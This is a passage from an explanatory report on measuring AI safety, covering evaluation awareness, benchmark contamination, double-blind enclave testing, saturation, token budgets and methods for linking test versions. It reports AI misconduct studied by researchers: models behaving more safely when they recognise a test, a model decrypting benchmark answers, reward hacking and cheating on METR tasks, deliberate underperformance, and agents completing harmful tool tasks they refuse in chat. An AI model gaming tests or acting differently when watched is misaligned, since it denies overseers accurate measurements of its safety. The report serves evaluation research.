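| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is important, because the same 43% could mean opposite things. Suppose a model recognises 43% of the harmful requests as tests. If it gives harmful answers to 2% of those and 6% of the rest, it scores about 4.3% and passes, although its rate with real users is 6%. If instead it relaxes when it thinks nothing is at stake, and gives harmful answers to 6% of the recognised requests and 2% of the rest, it scores 3.7%, although its rate with real users is only 2%.

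Research has found that test awareness can make models either less or more likely to comply with harmful requests. The guide *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, cooperated more with misuse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. The experiment also shows that Anthropic can measure the effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a study of openly available models, found that test awareness can make models comply more readily with harmful requests if the consequences don't seem real.

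An outside test suggests that awareness of being tested makes a large difference to the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The figures for Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used one obvious sentence in one environment.

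*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests with the same models in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. A model may therefore do badly on a safety test because it has guessed the wrong purpose, for example by mistaking a warning for an obstacle it should overcome.

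Models do not always say so when they believe they are being tested, so counting only the times they mention it gives an incomplete count. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated a model's internal activity into text and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

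In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and monitoring methods from pretraining data, but says the case for this rests largely on intuition and conceptual arguments so far. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment with filtering later in training. Researchers removed every training example that showed evaluation awareness, but it still increased as training went on.

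### Canaries, secret items and rewritten items

The easiest defence against contamination is a canary string, a unique run of characters that a test's maker puts in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete the documents that contain it. OpenAI's audit recommends strict filtering for canaries, along with password protection for published test files. But canaries depend on developers filtering their data and on everyone who copies the test keeping the string. Someone who quotes three harmful requests from the test on a forum will probably leave the string out.

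Encryption can also fail when the model has tools. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not train on. The test's maker would feed each question to a model and release only the intermediate numbers needed to begin an answer, without the words. Other models would need those numbers translated, and the translation could change the scores. Anyone who loaded the numbers into the original model could probably also ask it to repeat the question.

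Secret test items avoid these problems as long as they stay secret. OpenAI recommends tests privately written by experts, but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that secrecy also prevents a developer from training a model to behave safely only on specific test tasks, or to hide its abilities on them.

New versions of old items can help detect distributional contamination. Angulo and colleagues advise testers to decide before scoring which changes, such as new names or numbers, leave the task essentially the same, and to report scores on both versions. Singh's results suggest that such changes can't remove all the benefit of exposure. For the harmful requests, new scenarios written from scratch would be safer than rewordings.

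### A double-blind test

A secret test of a company's model usually stops being secret when the tester uses it. The model runs on the company's servers, so the tester has to send the test prompts there and trust the company not to keep them. The alternative is for the company to give the tester the model's weights, which companies rarely do.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot evaluation in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The partners were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit software developer OpenMined, MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

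The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip also produces a signed hash of the software it has loaded. The technical report, by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, sets out seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares the requests and the evaluation code.
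2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for the signed hash and check that it is running the software they expect.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to develop against.
5. Each uploads its real files and code, and may black out the parts of the code that are trade secrets.
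6. Each reviews the other's code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they have agreed on.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on requests from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before. The requests covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute tested the same model on its own private requests about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the requests nor the model's responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute had used only public material, which consisted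 of the old model GPT-2 and, as Trask and colleagues report, five rows of a biology dataset.

The main result is that the procedure works when both sides have real secrets to protect. The technical report publishes no safety scores, so outsiders learn nothing new from it about how safe Gemini is. It identifies legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost, as the main bottleneck, and gives automating most of this work as a goal.

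The protection was also weaker than the seven steps suggest. Google's code relied on proprietary components that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matches the published source code, and Google's own services sign and verify the report that identifies the running software.

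Those weaknesses matter because Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model. An enclave is supposed to be safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against the user. In most uses the cloud provider has little reason to do so, but Google would have benefited from seeing the requests. There is no sign that it tried to see them, but the pilot only reduced the need to trust Google and didn't remove it.

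Even a perfect enclave would prevent only future leaks of the requests. It can't show whether the model had already trained on similar requests or recognised the test. The steps also don't establish that the weights in the enclave are the ones served to users, a gap that *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found at every provider. The largest models would need a secure cluster of many graphics chips, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fits on one.

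### Secrecy against scrutiny

OpenAI could find 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks, the tests and the reference solutions. If the benchmark had been secret, its owner might never have paid for six engineers to review each task, and nobody else could have reviewed them.

In double-blind testing, the developer can't see the model's responses. If its model fails by two answers, the developer can't check whether the grader was wrong about them, or see a dangerous answer that it needs to fix. The parties should agree beforehand on who may inspect such answers.

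For most tests, a partial release would allow some outside scrutiny without exposing the whole test. For example, the owner could split a set of 2,000 harmful requests at random, publish one half and keep the other secret. Outsiders could look for faults in the published half, and because the split is random, the secret half should have faults at a similar rate.

The owner could then run each new model on both halves. If later models score more than about 2 points higher on the published half, those requests were probably in their training data, and the score on the secret half is more trustworthy. Requests about nerve agents are an exception and shouldn't be published, because a list of good questions could help someone make a nerve agent. An independent reviewer would have to inspect the full list of those requests instead of the public.

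## When threats change and the frozen test does not

Keeping half of the harmful requests secret may prevent them from leaking, but they can still become outdated. A list written three years ago contains requests for a chatbot to describe harmful acts, whereas some people now ask an AI agent to carry them out on a phone. There are good arguments both for keeping the old list unchanged and for changing it, but each has at least one premise that is too strong.

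### The argument for freezing

1. The purpose of a safety score is to compare a model with an earlier one.
2. A difference between two scores shows a difference between the models only if the measurement stayed the same.
3. Freezing every part of the test keeps the measurement the same.
4. So testers should freeze their safety tests.

The first premise is true of many tests but not all. A government that wants to know whether one particular model can break into a company's network can't learn that from the previous model's score.

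The second premise holds up well. Li and colleagues got scores more than 20 points apart by running one model through different software, so the gap can't be attributed to the model. The premise is slightly too strong, because a tester who has measured the effect of a change can correct for it. Keeping the measurement constant is also not enough by itself, since luck or leaked test items can give two equally safe models different scores.

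The third premise is the weakest, because the same procedure can reveal more of one model's ability than another's. Suppose testers give each model 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per hacking task. The older model solves 20% of the tasks and the newer one 30%. With 50 million tokens, the older model solves 24% and the newer one 55%. Both comparisons treat the models equally, but the gap grows from 10 points to 31 with the larger budget.

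### The argument against freezing

1. A safety score matters only if the test represents present misuse and present model abilities.
2. Both of these change.
3. A frozen test does not change with them.
4. So scores on a frozen test stop mattering, and testers should keep changing it.

The first premise is too strong, because people still ask for help with nerve agents and stalking. A new model that gives harmful answers to 8% of the old requests is unsafe, however old the list is. An old test therefore remains useful for detecting unsafe models long after a pass has stopped being reassuring.

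The second premise is right, though the speed of change varies by subject. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks decay slowly, but security benchmarks decay as fast as people disclose and patch vulnerabilities. It cites datasets for detecting network intrusions that were obsolete within two years of release but stayed in wide use for over a decade.

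A change in models' abilities can alter what a score means even if the misuse stays the same. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. Suppose an old model answers 3% of the harmful requests with recipes that don't work, and a new one answers 1% with recipes that do. The harmful-answer rate has fallen by two thirds, but the danger has grown. A test that graded severity could reveal this, but only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks in their review distinguish levels of harm.

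The conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. If the old test is not enough, that is a reason to add a new one. Editing the old test would also prevent the developer from comparing new models with earlier ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues want security benchmarks to work like a consumer price index, with a set of tasks that changes as the threats do, but they accept that testing on live systems makes results harder to compare over time.

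### Three claims that need different setups

Much of the disagreement disappears once testers say what a score is meant to show. OpenAI's playbook for outside testers distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different setup for each. The last column below applies these distinctions to a setup left unchanged for three years.

| Claim | Setup it needs | Effect of a three-year-old setup |
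|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would have | Probably understates the model |
| Model A does better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen beforehand | Still valid, but only for the old tasks and conditions |
| The safeguards withstand misuse | The strongest credible attack by a specified kind of attacker, within a set budget | Probably overstates the safeguards |

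The argument for freezing is about the second claim, and the argument against is mostly about the other two. Fixed sets of attacks understate what attackers can achieve when they adapt to the defences. But OpenAI warns that testers may also exaggerate the risk if they give a simulated attacker too large a budget.

The list of 1,000 harmful requests supports a comparison but not a claim about safeguards against a determined attacker, because the developer sends each request once, as written. The playbook leaves open how to test what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its users.

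### When every model reaches the top

A test is saturated when the best models all score close to its ceiling and it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best model's score s₁ and the fifth-best model's score s₅ by the standard error of that gap, and turned the result into an index:

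R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the error, and near 0 when the gap is large compared with the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues call high.

That count depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of items to stop very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best model gives harmful answers to 1% of the 1,000 requests and the fifth-best to 3%. The 1,000 requests then count as about 32, and the index is 0.72. Counting all 1,000 makes the gap 3.2 standard errors and the index almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, but the order of the benchmarks changed little, so the order is more trustworthy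 than the count.

Larger tests in the study were also less saturated, but partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which is smaller for larger tests. Private test data didn't seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

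Saturation can be good news. If every model refuses nearly all the harmful requests, the test no longer ranks them, but it still shows that they all pass. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself and a problem only when it doesn't reflect real mastery.

In a test of dangerous abilities, saturation is more serious, because the tester needs to know how far beyond the hardest task a model could go. Two organisations have run into this with a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a curve that is equivalent to

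P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Suppose β is 1 and all five take exactly 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would solve all five in one attempt each about 48% of the time, and a model with a horizon of 1,000 hours about 92% of the time. A perfect result would barely help to distinguish two models whose horizons differ by a factor of ten.

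METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used. It had already enlarged the task set once, and in a February progress report it described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem with its hacking tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

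METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The older tasks, which a program could mark, were misleading because they were too short to measure the best models' coding and left out kinds of judgement at which those models are still weak. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

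### Tools and misuse that the test predates

A test can also become outdated before its scores reach the ceiling, because people start using models in ways that its items don't cover. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% test only for known risks, using triggers that their makers chose in advance. Another 33 test for new examples of familiar problems, and just two test for failures that nobody had anticipated. Only 34% of the benchmarks document which risks they leave out, so someone reading a good score may not realise that the test doesn't cover a newer kind of misuse.

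The largest recent change is that models can act by calling tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested whether refusals in conversation carry over to tool use, with 2,304 prompts and five models. Models often refused an unsafe request in text but went ahead with it when they could call a tool. In the worst case, this happened with 66% of the requests refused in chat.

Part of the explanation may be that the model recognises the harm in both settings but something suppresses its refusal when it is choosing an action. The study found that the internal signal behind refusals was weaker during tool use in four of the five models. But suppression can't be the whole explanation, because restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five. A developer therefore can't assume that better refusals in chat will fix the problem.

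An older format can also make a model look less safe than it is. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. Some complied at the first step and refused only partway through the task. A test that looked only at the first response would count those as failures. But four openly available models, including AutoGLM-Phone and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, did not refuse at any stage.

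So far, models' weights have stayed fixed between releases, so testers have had a stable object to test. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users. A coding assistant might gradually learn to refuse less, because most users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons. Its test result would then go out of date with no new release to prompt another test. The article describes this as a future problem for the most advanced models.

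### Budgets chosen for older models

The token limit in a frozen test may be too low for newer models, even if it was generous when the tester chose it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security firm Irregular, explains that many earlier models soon got stuck on hacking tasks, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost. This changed with models released around November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

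AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Those two results would fall on opposite sides of a safety policy's 20% threshold, although they describe the same model on the same tasks.

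The effect also appears in AISI's cyber ranges, which are longer tests where a model has to attack a simulated company network in many steps. OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on a range by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that result was not the models' limit.

Scaffolds go out of date too. An agent working on a long task eventually produces more text than it can take in at once. Newer scaffolds use compaction, which preserves the important parts of the earlier work so the agent can continue. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with compaction, and a scaffold frozen before the technique was common would have understated what the model could do.

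AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons, and says that this understates what the best models can do. It does so because a constant limit lets it compare models over time, and because success rates without one are too high to calculate a horizon. Under this limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months.

The token limit is sensible for that comparison, but it may hide part of the trend as well as part of each model's ability. AISI notes that recent models gain disproportionately from more tokens, as in the invented example where the gap grew from 10 points to 31. If so, ability with a realistic budget has been growing faster than the frozen test shows. This may not hold outside hacking, since AISI cites METR results suggesting that more tokens don't help in the same way on some software tasks.

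A tester can run both the old token budget to track the trend and a large one to estimate the risk. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost roughly $10,000.

### Mistakes that a frozen test preserves

A frozen test keeps its faults, and they can go unnoticed for months, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed. OpenAI had recommended this bug-fixing benchmark as a replacement for the contaminated SWE-bench Verified. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automatic filter then flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. A separate review by five software engineers per task found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks overall were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

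A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept an incomplete fix. Others, as in SWE-bench Verified, require details that the instructions don't mention, which favours a model that has seen the original code. These faults can raise one model's score and lower another's, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the scores.

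OpenAI notes that AI models now make such faults much easier to find, which is a good reason to re-audit an old test even if it passed inspection when new.

A grader's faults can also matter more as models improve. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the grader instead of doing the work. OpenAI reports that excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. If METR had relied on a frozen automatic grader alone, it would have published the 13-hour figure.

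The next case was harder to correct. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Under METR's usual rule, which counts every cheating attempt as a failure, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

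METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Setting a rule in advance prevents a tester from picking the most convenient figure, but the figure the rule produces can still be wrong. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, in which case counting the attempt as a failure understates the model's ability. The choice of rule hardly matters for a model that rarely cheats, but it changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.

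The analysis code can be wrong as well. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program for calculating time horizons mistakenly included an extra penalty in its curve fitting. Leaving the code unchanged would have kept the method consistent, but the results would have stayed wrong. METR corrected the code and recorded the date on its public results page.

### A better score on the old test and a failure on the new one

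Suppose a developer froze its list of 1,000 requests three years ago, when its models could only chat. Last year's model gave harmful answers to 40 of them (4%), and this year's gives harmful answers to 15 (1.5%). This year's model can also operate a phone, so the developer writes 500 new tasks that ask it to do something harmful through apps. The model completes 150 of them (30%). The pass mark for both tests is 5%.

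The improvement on the old list is about 3.4 standard errors, too large to put down to chance. If the developer can also rule out leaked requests and tuning on the list, the new model is less likely to answer requests of this kind harmfully. The 30% on the phone tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 34%, so the model clearly fails the new test. But this doesn't show that it is more dangerous than last year's model, because the developer hasn't run last year's model on that test.

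To find out, the developer could give last year's model the same phone tools and record what happens on each task:

| Model | Refused | Tried and failed | Completed the harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| This year's | 60% | 10% | 30% |

In these results, the new model refuses three times as often but also completes three times as many harmful tasks. Last year's model was mostly harmless because it was bad at using a phone. Reporting only the refusal rate would show progress, while reporting only the completion rate would hide the improvement in refusals.

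The scores support different conclusions:

| Conclusion | Old chat test | New phone test |
|---|---|---|
| The new model gives fewer harmful answers to this kind of chat request | Yes, if leaks and tuning are ruled out | No evidence |
| The new model meets the 5% mark for this kind of chat request | Yes, on the same condition | No evidence |
| The new model is safe to release with phone tools | No evidence | No, it fails |
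| The new model is more dangerous with phone tools than last year's | No evidence | Yes, but only once both have taken the test |
| The safeguards withstand a determined attacker | No evidence | The model already fails without one |

Combining the two scores would make things worse, because the verdict would depend on how many phone tasks the developer wrote. Across all 1,500 items, the new model fails on 165, or 11%. If the developer had written only 100 phone tasks and the model had completed 30 of them, the combined failure rate would be 45 out of 1,100, or 4.1%, and the model would pass. Setting a separate pass mark for each test avoids this.

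The developer might still release the model for chat alone. The old score gives some support for that, provided that users can't connect the model to tools themselves and their use of chat still roughly matches the old test requests. The developer would need better safeguards and another test before releasing the model with phone access.

The old list remains useful while the developer works on those safeguards. Suppose retraining brings the rate on the phone tasks down to 4%, but the harmful-answer rate on the old requests rises from 1.5% to 6%. The developer could not have learned from the phone tasks alone that fixing the new problem had brought back an old one.

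## Updating a test without losing comparability

Repairing faulty requests or replacing leaked ones improves a test, but the developer can't add the new scores to the old graph until it knows how scores on the two versions relate. The same problem arose in US schools in the 1980s, when changes to a national reading test produced a drop in scores that almost nobody thought was real.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

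The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests about 100,000 American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 to compare each cohort with earlier ones. Between 1984 and 1986, the reading scores of the 9- and 17-year-olds fell steeply. The drop among the 17-year-olds amounted to about two years of learning. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director doubted the result because the 13-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline.

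*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the changes NAEP had made to the test, but their effect could not be estimated from the available data. An expert panel found that the 1986 test was given 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and asked pupils more questions about their background, but the panel did not agree on what caused the decline. One of its 15 members, Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and pointed to the move away from phonics, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988).

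To find out, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils in 1988. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the results and ends with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Reading had slipped slightly between 1984 and 1986 and recovered by 1988, according to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The steep drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) names the order of the questions as part of the cause. The researchers still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP left them out of its published trend.

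A hash of each 1984 question would have matched in 1986, because only the questions' context had changed. NAEP's staff investigated only because the drop was too large to believe. If a new version of the harmful-request test lowers the rate from 5.6% to 4.7%, the developer will probably mistake the drop for progress.

### Bridge runs

NAEP's 1988 study bridged two versions of a test. In AI testing, a bridge run means running the same model on both the old and new versions. This is easier with models than with pupils, because a model with fixed weights learns nothing from the first version to help it on the second.

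Suppose the developer replaces its 1,000 harmful requests with a subtler list, version 2. Model A gives harmful answers to 8% of the requests in version 1 and 14% in version 2. The newer Model B is tested only on version 2 and gives harmful answers to 10%. B does better than A on version 2, the only list both models take, but comparing B's 10% with A's 8% on version 1 would make B look worse.

To continue the old graph, the developer also needs an estimate of what B would have scored on version 1. Subtracting the 6 points that A gained would give 4%, but the same subtraction would give a model with 5% on version 2 a rate of −1%. Log-odds avoid such impossible results:

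logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

A's shift = logit(0.14) − logit(0.08) = −1.815 + 2.442 = 0.627

B on version 1 = logit(0.10) − 0.627 = −2.824, or about 5.6%

With a 5% pass mark, B passes if the developer converts its score by subtraction but fails if the developer uses log-odds. The developer should therefore choose the conversion method before seeing B's result.

The calculation assumes that the new version raises every model's log-odds by the same amount, and the developer can't test that with a single bridge model. Suppose the developer also runs model C, whose rate rises only from 4% to 5%. Using C's shift of 0.234 would put B at 8.1% on the old scale, slightly worse than A. Sampling error adds uncertainty even if the assumption is exactly right. If each of the three measured rates behind the 5.6% comes from 1,000 independent requests, the 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 7.8%.

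Leaked requests can badly distort a bridge run. Suppose the two versions are equally hard, but model A trained on some of version 1, which lowered its rate there from 14% to 8%. Model B has seen neither version and would score 10% on both. A's leaked answers would make version 1 look easier, so the bridge run would put B's rate on version 1 at 5.6% instead of 10%.

*SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) revises SciCode, a test of scientific programming in which each problem has several subproblems that build on each other. Experts reviewed all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the grader to reject correct solutions. Hu and colleagues corrected 64 problems and dropped one that had no definite answer. They then did a bridge run, testing twelve models on the old and new versions with the same software. The first two columns of figures below give the share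 of subproblems solved, and the last column gives the change in log-odds calculated from those shares.

| Model | Original | Corrected | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 3.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 2.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 1.67 |

If Kimi K3 had been the only bridge model, applying its shift would have given GPT-5.6 Sol an estimated 91% on the original test, where it actually scored 58%. The assumption fails here because a subproblem that rejects correct answers caps every model's score at the same level. The best models had bunched together below that cap, so no formula can determine from an old score of about 58% whether a model should have scored 89% or 98%.

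The old and new SciCode scores can be compared only through models that have been run on both versions. A public leaderboard lists scores on the original for 280 model configurations, and their owners would have to run them again on the new version. Regrading saved answers would not be enough, because the corrections also added missing details to the questions. Hu and colleagues report that the rankings also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first to sixth on complete problems. Its original first place was weak evidence of an advantage, because it had led by only one problem out of 64.

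A developer planning a bridge run should therefore choose several models that differ in how safe they are and who made them, and publish the shift in score for each. If the shifts roughly agree, the developer can convert old scores and give a margin of error. If they don't, it should start a new graph. Including some models with public weights helps, because the developer can store them and run them again years later.

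### Anchor items

A bridge run, which tests the old model on both versions, is impossible once the provider withdraws that model. The developer can still link the versions by keeping some version 1 requests in version 2 and comparing the new model's answers to these anchor items with the old model's saved answers. If the new model does better than the old one on the anchor items, but worse on the rest of version 2 than the old one did on the rest of version 1, the new requests are probably harder.

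Anchors work only if they are as hard as before. Florida's reading test for third-graders used 28 of them. In 2006 the share of pupils who reached the proficient level jumped by 8 points to 75%, after years of gains averaging a point or two, and in 2007 it fell back to 69%. Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007), in *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test*, found that the anchor questions had moved about 19 places nearer the beginning in 2006, where pupils tend to find questions easier. They thought by far the most likely explanation for the jump was that pupils did well on the anchors because of the move, and the calculation counted this as better reading. They also thought some of the rise was real. They advised against rescoring the 2006 tests because no suitable formula could undo the effect of the move.

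The order of the 1,000 harmful requests shouldn't matter, since each goes to the model in a separate conversation. But every request comes with standing instructions, tools and a token limit, and changing any of these could make an anchor easier or harder. The developer has to keep them the same for the anchors, even if it updates them for the new items.

Safety tests also need more anchors than school tests, because failures are rare. Suppose version 2 contains 200 requests from version 1. A gave harmful answers to 16 of them (8%) and B to 11 (5.5%). The difference is only about one standard error. The developer would need to use many more anchors or choose requests that models often fail.

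Even good anchors can't make scores interchangeable between tests of different things. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, distinguishes equating from linking. Equating adjusts for small differences in difficulty between versions built to the same detailed plan, so that their scores are interchangeable. Linking relates tests with different content and depends on much stronger assumptions, which may stop holding later. A developer could equate two lists of chat requests, but could at best link a chat test to a test in which the model operates a phone.

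### Item response theory

With item response theory, a tester can take account of how hard each question is, instead of applying one shift to the whole test. A common form gives the chance that model i answers request j safely as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is how safe the model is, bⱼ is how hard the request is to handle safely, and aⱼ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering safely. If a is 1, a model with θ = 2 safely answers a request with b = −1 about 95% of the time and one with b = 1 about 73%.

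A computer estimates all these numbers together from a large table of models' answers. Anchor items put both versions on one scale, so the tester can calculate what model B would have scored on version 1. The log-odds shift in the bridge run is the special case in which all the requests in a version are equally hard and a is 1 throughout. NAEP began using item response theory in its 1984 redesign, and the theory helped it replace questions while continuing its trend.

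The largest application of item response theory to AI safety so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the language models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A new version of a test with more contextual cases and fewer plain refusals would therefore measure a different mixture of these factors, and scores would shift by different amounts for different models.

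The study also found that about ten items could be enough to estimate a model's full score on several of the benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97–99%. The items have to be chosen adaptively, each based on the model's answers so far. If a model easily refuses the first few requests, the next ones are harder, because another easy request would reveal little.

Ten items can be used to estimate a model's score on all 1,000 only because 192 earlier models have already answered the full set. The estimate could be wrong for a model that behaves differently from those 192, and any fault in the full benchmark will affect it too. A ten-item test will almost certainly fail to detect a model that gives dangerous instructions in reply to two requests in 1,000.

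A test run of ten requests shows the company that hosts the model far fewer items than a run of 1,000, so the list stays secret for longer. But a leak can distort a short adaptive test more, because the test tends to choose the same informative items for models of similar safety. If a developer trains its model on ten leaked requests out of 1,000, the model's score on the full test changes by at most 1 point, but those ten determine the whole result of a short test that chooses them.

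A tester can reduce this risk by choosing at random among, say, the 50 most informative items at each step. Short tests are probably best for frequent checks between full evaluations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their method could detect when a provider had changed the model behind a service and catch simple cases of a model deliberately doing badly.

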